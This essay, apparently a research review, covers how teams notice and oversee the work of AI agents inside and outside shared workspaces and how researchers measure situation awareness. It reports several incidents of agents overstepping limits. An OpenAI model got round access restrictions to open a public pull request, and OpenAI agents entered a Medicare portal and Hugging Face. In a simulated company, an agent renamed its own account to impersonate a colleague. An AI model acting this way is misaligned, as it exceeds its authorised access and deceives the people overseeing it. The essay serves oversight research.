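Automated checks reduce the number of requests, which lets one person run more agents. Anthropic's check is designed to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's environment. It might stop an unexpected email to a supplier. It probably wouldn't stop an agent from deleting the sentence about faulty goods, because anyone can restore it from the file's history, so the owner still has to find changes like that in her review. Anthropic recommends that people continue to review the agent's actions for major changes to live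 systems.

People seem to engage more with plans than with permission requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval and 3% of its permission requests, though the two rates aren't directly comparable because someone may reject a plan simply to improve it. But a plan lets the user make one decision about the whole job while she is still thinking about what she wants, whereas a request to run a single command arrives later and out of context.

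Another approach is to have people commit to their own answer before they see the agent's proposal, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* lists as one way to support oversight. The owner might write down which suppliers need to hear about the new refund period before looking at the agent's list of recipients. This takes longer than pressing a button to approve the list, so it suits a few important decisions better than dozens of routine ones.

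### Comparing ways to supervise

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four strategies with 48 people, using agents that operated live websites. The strategies differed in how people delegated the work and how closely they stayed involved.

The supervision strategy affected how often people faced a problematic action more consistently than it affected whether they could correct one once it was visible. Agents took fewer problematic actions when people supervised through plans, but people's success at intervening in the remaining ones didn't improve as much. No strategy got the best ratings from participants on every measure.

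This resembles the gap in Long and colleagues' results, although the two studies measured different things. In both, the way people organised the work had a clearer benefit overall than it did for correcting an agent. This suggests that the owner would gain more from settling the plan and permissions before starting five agents than from planning to watch them closely.

Chen and colleagues' interviews suggest that people sometimes fail to intervene, even when they have a stop button, because they don't recognise during the run that their judgement is needed. A request to "allow the agent to send an email" looks like every other request. A more specific alert, such as "This tells a supplier that our refund period is 14 days from today. Have you agreed that with your colleagues?", gives the owner a reason to stop, though it would lose its effect if every alert were written that way.

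## What do teammates see of an agent that someone else is running?

The website owner's three colleagues get none of her alerts, because she runs the agent. She instructs it in a private chat, and they see only what it leaves in the shared material. When the colleague who answers customers opens the returns page, a diff shows him how the text changed. It doesn't show him:

- what the website owner asked for, and what she told the agent to leave alone
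- whether she wanted the sentence about faulty goods removed
- which drafts she rejected
- whether the session has ended or will change the page again this afternoon
- whether she read the page before she accepted it

He most needs to know whether she read it, because that determines how carefully he has to read it himself.

### How well people guess at a colleague's AI use

A large, tidy change used to suggest skill and effort, but it may now mean only that someone used AI. In *Students' Perception Accuracy of Partners' AI Use*, Graf, Beinstingel and colleagues (2026) surveyed 103 pairs of students three times during a month-long programming project. Partners could see each other's code in a shared repository, but not how their partner had produced it. Each student reported how much of their own programming involved AI and estimated the same for their partner.

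At the start, 24% of pairs had substantially conflicting views of which partner relied on AI more, and 14% still did near the end. Partners' views moved closer in 49% of pairs and further apart in 25%. Students were also poor at guessing what their partners used AI for. Across ten kinds of task, the correlation between their estimates and their partners' own answers was 0.34 in the middle of the project and 0.27 near the end. At mid-project, students underestimated how often their partners had AI write a whole feature, which is the use most like handing a job to an agent.

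Pairs whose views conflicted more at the start got lower project scores, especially if they had done worse on an earlier programming test. The conflicting views may not have caused the lower scores, since partners who rarely talk might misjudge each other and also produce worse work. The measure also captures agreement more than accuracy, because two partners who agree on who uses AI more score well on it even if both are wrong about how much.

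A private session can also replace conversations that would have kept colleagues informed. In *A Preliminary Study on the Impact of AI* (2026), a member of a software team said, "Instead of asking my colleagues for advice, I end up asking the AI." When he asked a colleague, that person also learned what he was working on. In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), one of the teams working to a deadline called AI a "multiplier for personal work not team work" and recorded idle time while it waited for the people choosing the dataset. The paper presents the link between private sessions and weaker teamwork as a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by comparing how much people communicate in teams with and without AI under the same time pressure.

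### Dourish and Bellotti's argument against reports

The obvious remedy is for the website owner to post a report to the group. Dourish and Bellotti (1992), in *Awareness and Coordination in Shared Workspaces*, explain why a team shouldn't rely on this. They examined writing tools in which authors informed each other through annotations, messages and logs of their edits. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

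1. The person who writes a report does extra work, and the rest of the group gets the benefit. Grudin had already linked this mismatch to the failure of some collaborative systems.
2. The writer has to decide what readers need, but that depends on what each reader is doing. The same report may be too detailed for one colleague and irrelevant to another.
3. The writer also controls the delivery. Readers can't browse the information when it becomes relevant, or easily separate the parts that matter to them from the rest.
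4. Software should therefore collect the information while people work and display it in the shared workspace, where colleagues can look at it when they need it.

Dourish and Bellotti call this shared feedback. It can also help people who were away. Some editors already put change bars in the margin next to altered text, and Dourish and Bellotti suggest that such marks could also show who made a change and what kind it was.

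They based their case on recordings of four groups of three designers, who planned an unstaffed post office in a shared text editor called ShrEdit. The designers sat in separate rooms with an audio or video link. They could see each other's text as it was typed, and they moved easily between working alone and together. One might stop typing, watch a colleague's paragraph appear and start a discussion about it.

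However, the designers also talked almost constantly and often told each other what they were doing. Before changing a claim that the post office would have "no salaries to pay", one of them said that it should be "fewer". The study therefore shows shared feedback working alongside spoken reports. It had no comparison group without one or the other, so it doesn't establish that shared feedback can replace reports.

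### Does the argument hold for agents?

The first premise is much weaker for agents, because an agent can write a report in seconds. Someone still has to check it, and if the website owner doesn't, her colleagues have to. The effort of writing also used to limit how much people sent. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* describes a team that received a summary of hypotheses that Claude had drafted. The summary took little effort to write, but it was full of acronyms without any context, and members struggled to understand it.

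The second premise still holds. An agent can write a separate report for each of the shop's four owners, which few people would bother to do. But it would need to know what each owner is responsible for and working on that day. A description of the bookkeeper's job probably wouldn't mention that she had promised a customer a late refund on Monday.

Agents weaken the third premise because readers can ask questions. A colleague could ask what happened to the returns page when he needed to know, and get as much detail as he wanted. This works only if he has access to the session's records and suspects there is something to ask about. The person who keeps the accounts has no reason to ask about a payment setting she assumes is unchanged.

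Dourish and Bellotti's conclusion therefore still applies, but for somewhat different reasons. The writer's effort matters less now and the reader's time matters more. Information that software collects from the work also has an advantage they didn't need to consider, because it doesn't depend on the agent's own account, which is often incomplete. A note beside the changed paragraph could read "Website owner's agent, Tuesday night, asked to shorten the refund period". Teammates would spend no time on it until they read that paragraph. But software can't display a request in the shared workspace if it stays in a private chat.

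### Fourteen teams with agents in the document

Lehmann and colleagues designed their shared editor to bring those requests into the document. Co-writers create agents by filling in a CV-like profile and write the agents' tasks in a list. Everyone can open, edit and use every profile and task. Agents reply in comments and never edit the text directly, so a co-writer must decide whether to accept each suggestion. Each profile keeps a history of the agent's tasks, including the passages it selected and its stated reasons.

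Thirty people, mostly university staff and students, used the editor for a week in 14 teams, nearly all of them pairs. They worked on their own writing projects or, if they had none, on an essay about AI.

Anyone could edit any agent, but people mostly left each other's agents alone. The teams created 39 agents and later made 11 changes to their profiles, ten of them by the agent's creator. In interviews, all but two teams described agents and tasks as belonging to whoever had created them. One participant said of a partner's agents, "I considered his agents to be him." Some people wanted an agent to match their own writing style, and others didn't want to come back and find it behaving differently.

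People were much more willing to share what the agents produced. They used each other's agents and acted on suggestions someone else had requested. The table covers 13 teams because one team's logs were missing.

| Where the suggestion came from | Who accepted it | Suggestions accepted | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A co-writer's comment | The same co-writer | 88 | 1.9 minutes |
| A co-writer's comment | Another co-writer | 48 | 59.6 minutes |
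| A comment the agent started while running a task | Any co-writer | 16 | 0.7 minutes |

When a co-writer had started the comment, someone else accepted 48 of the 136 suggestions, about a third. That person would never have seen them in a private chat. The average wait was about an hour, but a few very long waits raised it. The longest was nearly 23 hours, and some partners were working at different times.

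Agents started 376 comments while running tasks, but co-writers accepted only 16 of the suggestions in them. Some people felt overwhelmed and ignored many of the comments. Suggestions were more useful when an agent replied to a question about the passage someone was already working on.

The study didn't compare the editor with private chats, so it doesn't show whether partners understood each other's work better in the editor. It also provides little evidence about larger teams, where several people might expect someone else to deal with a suggestion.

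### Tools or teammates?

Lehmann and colleagues conclude that teams fitted the agents into their existing norms of authorship and control rather than treating them as team members. People mostly wanted to start an agent's work themselves, and only seven of the 67 tasks had an automatic trigger. One participant "really hated the idea of it doing stuff when I was not there". That participant's team pointed out that an agent can't take responsibility for a mistake.

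One participant, however, said that giving a task to an agent felt nearly the same as giving it to a co-author. The editor's design may also have encouraged people to see the agents as tools, because the agents could comment but not write in the document.

Some companies now present agents as teammates. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studies one called Team Agent, which joined over 20 teams at a large technology company for five months. It had its own account and a friendly persona, and it took part in group chats, shared documents and bug reports. It could also act without a request, for example by filing a bug after people discussed a fault in the chat.

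Interviews with 17 people from 11 teams showed that the agent struggled with the teams' unwritten rules for working together, which disrupted their work. The interviewees had no established idea of what the agent was, so each worked out separately how to treat it. They also thought it should earn its autonomy gradually. Some of the paper's authors had developed the agent, but a separate group of researchers ran the study and analysed the interviews.

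Other research on AI teammates often involves only one person and one AI, so it can't show what the rest of a team would notice. Qadri and colleagues cite a review by Hughes and Habli of 53 experiments, in nearly half of which one person gave instructions to one AI.

Giving an agent its own account and a place in the group chat lets colleagues see which actions were the agent's and read any requests people make there, which is useful whether or not they think of it as a teammate. But a human teammate who emailed a supplier would usually realise that a colleague needed to know, and would have to answer for not telling him. Qadri and colleagues argue that agents lack the social obligations and tacit knowledge this requires. A team would therefore do well to give the agent its own account but name a person who answers for its work. The evidence for this comes from interviews and a one-week study,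 and neither project measured how often colleagues missed an important change.

### What a visible session exposes

A team could make every session visible to everyone. Some people already use AI together. One developer in *A Preliminary Study on the Impact of AI* described colleagues opening a chatbot during a group discussion to get suggestions.

But people also write prompts that they wouldn't want colleagues to read. The website owner might ask a question that shows she doesn't understand the refund rules, or paste in a complaint about a supplier. If everyone could read her prompts, she might ask fewer questions or switch to a private account, and her colleagues would see even less. In Lehmann and colleagues' study, one participant wanted people to have agents that appeared only on their own screens.

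People may not need complete privacy to feel comfortable trying things out. Gautam, Webb and Jasim (2027), in *From Artifacts to Coordination*, asked seven groups of three strangers to plan a trip on a shared canvas. The groups used the centre for shared ideas and the edges for more private, exploratory work, although everyone could look there. One of the ShrEdit groups gave each designer a window that only that designer wrote in but everyone could read. The ShrEdit designers rarely used the windows that only they could see, though this may have been because they felt pressure to produce joint work.

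*Techniques for Addressing Fundamental Privacy and Disruption Tradeoffs in Awareness Support Systems* (Hudson and Smith, 1996) describes two linked tradeoffs. Sending more information about one's work lets colleagues know more but reduces the sender's privacy, while receiving more information helps the recipient keep up with others but causes more disturbance.

Hudson and Smith thought that these tradeoffs were fundamental at some level, but that designers could find better compromises by choosing carefully what to send. Roecker and Magerkurth (2007) dispute the assumption that the tradeoffs are fundamental. One of Hudson and Smith's own compromises was the shadow view, for people who worked at home:

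1. A camera takes one picture of the empty room, which colleagues see on their screens.
2. Software divides the picture into small squares and compares successive camera images to detect movement.
3. It darkens the squares where something moved and gradually lightens them again when the movement stops.

Colleagues can tell that someone is at the desk but can't see what she is wearing, because no live image leaves her computer.

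Software could similarly show who started an agent's session, its purpose and which files it is changing, but hide the prompts and rejected drafts. This is easy to build because the action log already stores most of these details separately. However, a hidden prompt might be the only record of why the sentence about faulty goods disappeared. The agent could draft a one-line purpose for the website owner to approve, and colleagues could ask her for the full prompt.

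In *Envisioning Sensemaking in Multi-Human, Multi-Agent Collaborative Knowledge Work*, Guan and Rieh (2026) propose a similar boundary. People would work with an agent in their own space and then submit a contribution to the shared one, with a record of who made it and the evidence behind it. The group could accept, revise or reject it. Guan and Rieh worry that colleagues who can't tell whether someone used AI to support their judgement or to replace it will either recheck everything or accept too much. Nobody has tested this concept with a team.

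An agent in a group chat creates another privacy problem, because it can read what everyone writes there. Team Agent's users could add "#NoAgent" to a message, document or bug report to stop the agent from reading it. The system also kept people's private conversations with the agent out of the context it used in group chats. This protects privacy but can leave colleagues without an explanation. If the website owner had asked for the refund change in a private message, the agent wouldn't have her request in context when a colleague asked about the change in the group chat.

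Hudson and Smith recommend giving the people who receive information at least some control over interruptions. One team in Lehmann and colleagues' study had an agent work only when everyone was offline, so its comments wouldn't interrupt anyone. A note beside a changed paragraph disturbs people less than a message to the whole group, but a change to the payment settings still calls for a direct alert to the person responsible.

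### When everyone assumes someone else has looked

If only the website owner can see a session, she knows she has to check it. If all four owners can see it, each may assume that someone else already has. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. It could happen even in a pair using Lehmann and colleagues' editor. Someone who accepts a suggestion an hour after a partner requested it may assume the partner has checked it, while the partner may take the acceptance to mean that it was checked then. The study didn't measure how carefully participants read the suggestions.

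*Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) simulated teams that analysed archaeological data. Each team had one AI agent and up to two simulated people. The score was 0.71 out of 1 when the agent worked alone, 0.69 or 0.68 with one simulated colleague (depending on that colleague's role), and 0.63 with two. The larger team exchanged more messages, but judging by its records, nobody seems to have taken responsibility for some of the checks.

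In another version, the team first wrote down who knew what and who was responsible for what, then chose which actions needed approval and who would give it. This raised the three-member team's score by 0.13. The gains for two-member teams were too small to be clear.

The simulation can't show that people leave checks to each other, because the same language model played every team member. The simulated members could also see only their own past actions, so the larger team may have done worse partly because its members knew too little about each other's work. The main comparison changed both the approvals and the shared record, so it is hard to credit the improvement to clearer responsibility alone.

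It would still make sense for the shop to assign each important change to a named person. Extra readers help less if they rely on each other or tend to miss the same things. A list of people who have opened the session could make matters worse, because a colleague may assume that someone on it has checked the work. A more useful entry would be "Refund setting: waiting for the bookkeeper to test an order from before the change". The other three would then know that nobody had checked it yet, and whom to ask.

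## How does a team learn what an agent did outside the shared workspace?

Assigning someone to check a change works only if somebody knows about the change. A diff of the repository shows the shop's owners the agent's nine edits, but not the changed help page, the new payment setting or the email to the supplier. With the right credentials, an agent could also write to a customer database or post in a public forum.

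### Why nobody notices

Feedthrough works only when colleagues share the object that changed. The email changed nothing that the four owners share, so they had nothing to notice. The payment setting did change, but only the person who keeps the accounts ever looks at it, and she seldom checks it.

People outside the team find out what the agent did. The supplier reads the email, and a customer discovers the new setting when an automatic refund doesn't arrive. The owners may then learn of the change through a reply or complaint from someone who assumes they already know.

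Gutwin and Greenberg limited their theory to the workspace, but they thought its basic structure could describe other kinds of awareness. When an agent works outside the workspace, nobody is watching it and there is no shared object to inspect, so the team can learn what it did only through intentional communication, which somebody has to arrange in advance.

### Who can see an effect, and who can undo it

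*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents recover when a tool call fails, divides the effects of tool calls into reversible, compensatable and irreversible. A further action can make up for a compensatable effect, as when a company refunds a customer it charged twice. For a team, it also matters who can see the effect.

| Action | Who sees the effect in the ordinary course of things | Can the owners undo it? |
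|---|---|---|
| Help page | Customers, and a colleague who opens the page once or twice a week | Yes, by restoring the old text |
| Payment setting | Customers whose automatic refunds stop | Partly: they can change the setting back, but have to make the missed refunds by hand |
| Email | The supplier | No, they can only send a correction |

An effect can become harder to undo the longer it goes unnoticed. Suppose two customers a day ask for a refund between 14 and 30 days after ordering. For the first two weeks after the change, all of them had ordered under the old terms, so 28 customers miss an automatic refund they were promised. Over the next 16 days the old orders gradually run out, and about 16 more customers miss theirs, bringing the final total to about 44. If the person who keeps the accounts hears about the change at breakfast, she might have only one refund to make, but if she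 first checks the setting after three months, all 44 customers will already have missed theirs.

### Why restoring the workspace isn't enough

Suppose the website owner dislikes the agent's changes and restores the repository to the previous day's version. This undoes the nine edits, but the supplier still has the email and the payment provider still stops automatic refunds after 14 days. The shop is now worse off in one respect, because its returns page promises 30 days again.

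Restoring the agent's session can also lead it to repeat actions, because it loses its record of everything it did after the restore point. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a security study that produced a double payment this way. Ordinary software can guard against this by attaching the same key to a repeated request, so that the service recognises it. But a language model writes the request again from scratch, and if the wording changes, a key based on the original wording no longer matches.

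Some newer systems record a compensating action for each change they make outside the workspace and carry it out when someone restores an earlier state. This would work for the payment setting, but not for changes that have no compensating action. The compensating action can also fail.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an effect outside the workspace that lasted after the company had removed its cause. In an internal test, a model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions asked for a pull request on GitHub, so the model got around the restrictions on outside access and opened a public one.

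OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other contestants had already read it. Six later record entries cite it, including one from another company's model, Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI says its monitoring of limited internal use revealed problems like this one, but doesn't say how long after the post it discovered it. The post disclosed only a training method, but closing the pull request would have done just as little to contain a leak of customers' addresses.

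### How the Medicare access came to light

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an internal model on research questions that it was supposed to answer from published statistics. One question was about government spending on medicines for skin conditions, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). While looking for the answer, the model gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Services Australia is responsible for the portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament.

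| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security staff document the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |

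The agent got in when it was still 18 June in the United States. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) uses that date, and by that count the email came 84 days later.

OpenAI discovered during a review of past runs that one of its agents had accessed an Australian government health portal. It began the review only after its agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, in July. Australian government systems had not detected the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

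Better detection would have shortened only part of the delay. After OpenAI documented the incident, it took at least 29 more days to tell anyone in Australia. Its email then sat unread for about a day and a half, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived. A small team can lose time at the same steps. The website owner might find the email to the supplier on Wednesday but not mention it until Friday, in a channel that the colleague who deals with suppliers doesn't read.

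OpenAI's account also changed. In its email to Services Australia, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its public statement, carried by IT-Online at the end of September, listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An early notice may therefore need correcting, but that is a poor reason to delay it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had learnt "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

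### A receipt for each outward action

The simplest remedy is a receipt, here meaning a short message that the team gets whenever an agent acts outside the workspace. For the payment setting, it might be:

"At 2:14 a.m., the website agent changed the automatic refund limit at the payment provider from 30 days to 14. The website owner had asked it to shorten the refund period. The bookkeeper needs to check the change."

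The receipt includes the old value because someone may want to restore it. It should appear where the team already works, such as in the group chat or beside the returns page. The software around the agent should write the receipt from the tool call, since agents leave a lot out of their reports. Three receipts a night would be easy to read, but an agent that sends hundreds of emails would need one grouped receipt, with anything unusual listed separately.

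The software can write a receipt only for actions it recognises as reaching outside the workspace. If the agent runs a script that contacts the payment provider, the log may show only that it ran a command. The GitHub post is a harder case because the model had got around the restrictions on outside access, so software that issues receipts only for approved routes would have missed it.

Receipts that cover only changes would also omit what an agent reads. In the Medicare case, the main concern was the information the agent had retrieved. A team whose agent can open private records outside the shared workspace also needs receipts for what it reads.

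### A separate identity for the agent

A receipt comes from the agent's side, but if the agent has its own account, the receiving system's records also show which actions were the agent's. For example, the payment provider's history shows that the agent, not the website owner, changed the refund limit, so the bookkeeper can find this out without the agent's log. She can also withdraw the agent's access without locking out the website owner.

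In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) describe an early version of this idea, an agent identifier, which is a mark on an output showing that an agent was involved. The mark could be a watermark on an image or an extra line in the header of a request to an online service. Its designers have to decide which outputs carry the mark, who can see it, and whether it identifies the particular agent or only shows that one was involved.

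The mail provider's records might identify the agent that sent the shop's email, but the supplier can't see those records. If the email carries the website owner's name, he will take the new terms as her considered decision unless the message includes a line disclosing that an agent sent it.

Chan and colleagues also suggested attaching an "agent card" to the identifier, which could describe the underlying system, the agent's permissions and goals, and the people responsible for it. A service could then turn away agents that don't meet its security standards. The researchers offered these ideas as options that needed more research and did not call for their immediate adoption.

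By 2026 parts of the idea were in use. For example, Team Agent had its own account, and OpenTelemetry had fields for identifying an agent, though its conventions still didn't require or recommend naming the person who asked for the work.

A separate account shows what an agent did only if the agent uses it. In the Medicare case, according to OpenAI's email, the model needed no private account or password. An agent with enough permissions can also change its identity. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent in a simulated company that needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. The agent, logged in to the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. The account still had the wrong name when the run ended. This would have misled anyone who relied on names in that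 chat, so an agent shouldn't have permission to edit the account that identifies it.

Identifiers also reduce privacy. Chan and colleagues point out that if agents do many things for people, records about the agents amount to records about the people. If every request carried a detailed card, the payment provider could learn a lot about how the shop divides its work.

### Comparing the two sets of records

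Chan and colleagues proposed that both the company running an agent and the services the agent uses keep activity logs. The company can see everything the agent receives and sends. A service sees only the requests that reach it, but it can better see what those requests do there. Comparing the two sets of logs can expose problems that neither would show alone.

| Agent's log | Receiving system's record | Possible explanation |
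|---|---|---|
| Success | Change | The action took effect |
| Success | No change | The agent changed a test account, or the service accepted the request but never carried it out |
| Error | Change | The service acted, but its reply got lost |
| No entry | Change | A person made the change, or the agent used a route that its log doesn't cover |

A lost reply is especially likely to cause problems because an agent that sees an error may try again. Suppose the shop's agent asks the payment provider to refund a customer. The provider issues the refund, but the connection drops before the reply arrives, so the agent repeats the request. The customer now has two refunds, while the agent's log shows one failure and one success.

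Sah and colleagues measured how often this happens by running each task twice, once normally and once with a fault that dropped the service's reply after the service had acted. Two small language models completed 83.5% of the normal runs. On the tasks they had completed normally, they recovered correctly from the lost reply only 46.7% of the time. When the software simply repeated failed calls, 53.3% of trials produced a duplicate effect. Larger models also duplicate actions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites another benchmark, LIMBO, in which frontier models duplicated an action in 56% to 74% of episodes where the first attempt was still under way or the request arrived a second time.

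The receiving service can prevent most of these duplicates. In three of the 12 tasks in Sah and colleagues' main test, the service recognised repeated requests by their key and ignored them, and no duplicates occurred. In five tasks without this protection, repeating the call produced a duplicate in all 400 trials. The shop's owners can't add the protection to a payment provider that lacks it, but they can set the agent's software to check whether the first refund went through before trying again.

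A team can't always compare records, because some services don't let customers see a history of changes, and some AI providers promise business customers that they will delete logs early or keep none. Someone also has to make the comparison, and if the bookkeeper does it only once a quarter, she will find the refund setting no sooner than she would have without it. A program could compare the records every night instead.

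The records can also match when an agent did something nobody wanted, such as sending the email to the supplier. And they may not show whether an action was allowed. OpenAI's agents also retrieved survey statistics from a health agency in the state of Victoria, using an exposed access key they had found. OpenAI said in its statement that it was unclear how accessible that information should have been, since this depends on the agency's policies.

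### Holding back what nobody can undo

Even a prompt receipt comes too late to stop an email. The software can instead hold the message in an outbox, tell the team, and send it at a set time unless someone objects. Unlike a request for approval, this lets the work go ahead if nobody answers. Chan and colleagues suggested a stricter version for actions with unusually large effects, in which the agent would pause until the company running it had confirmed the user's approval.

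An outbox also lets the software examine several actions together before any of them takes effect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a system called Cordon that does this. The precaution is sensible because OpenAI found with its long-running model that every step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved.

The delay has to be long enough for the people who might object to do so. The shop's agent wrote to the supplier at 1:50 a.m., so a ten-minute delay would have ended while all four owners were asleep. Holding the email until 11 a.m. the next working day would have given the colleague who deals with suppliers time to read it, and would hardly have bothered the supplier. The same wait might be a serious problem for a customer who can't log in to collect an order.

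A message can also go out of date while it waits to be sent. If the owners settle on 21 days and correct the returns page, the email will still contain the old figure of 14. The software should therefore check just before sending whether the page the email was based on has changed, and return the email to the agent if it has.

Silence is weak evidence that anyone agreed, so the most consequential messages should wait for a named person's approval, however long that takes.

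Someone also has to decide which actions to delay. Delaying only those that can't be reversed would hold the email but not the payment setting, which belongs in the outbox too. Anyone can change the setting back in a minute, but the refunds that customers miss in the meantime take much longer to put right.

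## Do people notice what agents changed, and how is that measured?

Holding the supplier email until 11 a.m. helps only if the colleague who deals with suppliers notices it there. Researchers have several ways to test whether people notice such things, but the methods don't all measure the same thing. On the morning after the refund change, a study could ask whether the person who keeps the accounts:

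- noticed that something in the payment settings had changed
- knew what had changed, which was the automatic refund limit, from 30 days to 14
- understood the consequence, that customers who ordered under the old terms would miss refunds the shop had promised them
- felt informed about the shop's payments

In Endsley's terms, noticing the change and knowing what it was are part of perception, while understanding its consequence takes comprehension and prediction. A person can feel informed without any of these. A bookkeeper whom nobody has told about the new limit has no reason to feel out of date. For the same reason, developers in Long and colleagues' study could rate how well they noticed when agents needed them, but their ratings don't show how many requests they missed.

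### Stopping the work to ask questions

The best-known test of what people know during a task is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (2018) describes how it works in a flight simulator. Researchers freeze the simulation at a random moment, blank all the displays and ask the pilot questions about the situation. They then compare the answers with what was happening in the simulation.

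*Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026) applied the method to people working with a robot. At three points in the task, the researchers paused the robot, turned the participant's headset display white and asked three questions about the robot and three about the surroundings. They chose these points in advance, so everyone faced comparable situations. Random timing, by contrast, keeps people from preparing for the questions.

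*Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* says the questions must be clear, relevant to the job and have answers that are plainly right or wrong. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), researchers asked what a robot teammate was doing, what it took into account in its decisions and what it would do next. Similar questions would suit an agent, such as "Which template is it editing?", "Does it apply the new period to existing orders?" and "What will it do after the templates?"

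Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, brought together 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies and 38 measurement tools. SAGAT had the most supporting evidence. In one of the reviews, it detected the expected difference in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended. These figures may overstate how well SAGAT works, since studies that find no difference are less likely to be published.

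Freezing the task is hard in real work. Researchers also have to write new questions for each task, and those questions can teach people what to watch. An agent that works overnight has finished by the time anyone arrives, so there is no task to freeze. Researchers could instead wait until the bookkeeper says she has caught up, close her screen and ask her the questions. But this tests what she remembers, though at work she could look up the refund limit.

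The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) allows for this by leaving the displays on and timing people's answers. It could show whether the bookkeeper takes five seconds or five minutes to find the new limit. However, SPAM detected only 64% of the expected differences in the studies that Moens and colleagues cover. It also lowered people's performance or added to their workload in six of 15 studies, while none of the 11 studies that looked for such effects from SAGAT found any.

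### Hits, false alarms and time

Another method is to show people a mixture of changed and unchanged items and ask which ones changed. A hit means correctly identifying a changed item, and a false alarm means calling an unchanged item changed. Counting only hits would give a perfect score to someone who answered "changed" every time. Researchers therefore calculate sensitivity, written d′, from both rates:

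d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Suppose the agent changed 10 of the shop's pages and left 10 others alone. A colleague identifies 6 of the changed pages and wrongly picks 2 of the unchanged ones, so his hit rate is 0.6 and his false-alarm rate is 0.2:

d′ = z(0.6) − z(0.2) = 0.253 − (−0.842) ≈ 1.1

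The table compares him with two other people.

| Person | Hits out of 10 | False alarms out of 10 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colleague | 6 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Someone quicker to answer "changed" | 8 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Someone guessing | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The person with 8 hits is more willing to say that a page changed, but no better at telling changed pages from unchanged ones. That willingness may still suit the shop if checking an unchanged page takes a minute and missing a changed one does far more harm.

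With so few items, the result is imprecise. One more hit would raise the colleague's d′ from 1.1 to about 1.4. The even mix of changed and unchanged items is also unrealistic, because an agent rarely changes half of a workspace. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) explains that people miss more targets when targets are rare, as with mammograms, where 3 to 5 in every 1,000 screenings show cancer. A colleague who catches six changes out of ten in a test may do worse when the agent has changed three pages out of 200. Airports reduce this problem by adding fake threat images to baggage scans, so that screeners see threats more often.

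Researchers can also measure how long people take to notice a change, such as the new refund setting, but the average time leaves out people who never notice. Suppose three out of ten people notice the setting within two minutes using one display, and nine out of ten notice it after ten minutes using another. The first display has the faster average, even though seven people missed the change. The share of people who have noticed after two minutes, ten minutes and so on is a better measure because it counts everyone. Researchers also need a way to tell when someone has noticed, and asking people to press a button makes them look for changes more than they otherwise would.

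### Where people look and how informed they feel

Eye tracking doesn't interrupt anyone, but it shows where people looked, not what they understood. The bookkeeper could look at "14 days" without remembering that it was 30 the day before. One review that Moens and colleagues include found ten studies that used eye tracking alongside SAGAT or a variant of it. Only four found a significant correlation between the two.

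Self-ratings are even easier to collect. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) gives the formula for the most popular one, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART. People rate ten aspects of their experience, which fall into three groups:

Awareness = understanding − (demand on attention − supply of attention)

Two people who rate their understanding the same can therefore get different scores because one had a busier morning. Most studies that Moens and colleagues cover found no significant correlation between SART scores and tests of what people knew. One explanation is that the ratings reflect confidence and workload. They may also depend on how the task went, since people tend to rate their awareness higher when they have just succeeded.

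### Confident people who missed the defect

*Looks Fine to Me* compares these kinds of evidence directly in a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. Each person used the agent to write six short Python functions. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the researchers' checks in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, where it was wrong but passed the checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. People could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent.

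In one task, the code had to keep a running total of each customer's charges and refunds, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal the bug, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal it.

People fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). The researchers traced what people did in every task, so they could see where each of the 43 failures occurred.

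| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The person relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| The person added only a general check, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to "check" the code | 23 |
| The person tested for a plausible problem, but the wrong one | 5 |
| The person's test exposed the defect, but they didn't recognise it | 5 |
| The person recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

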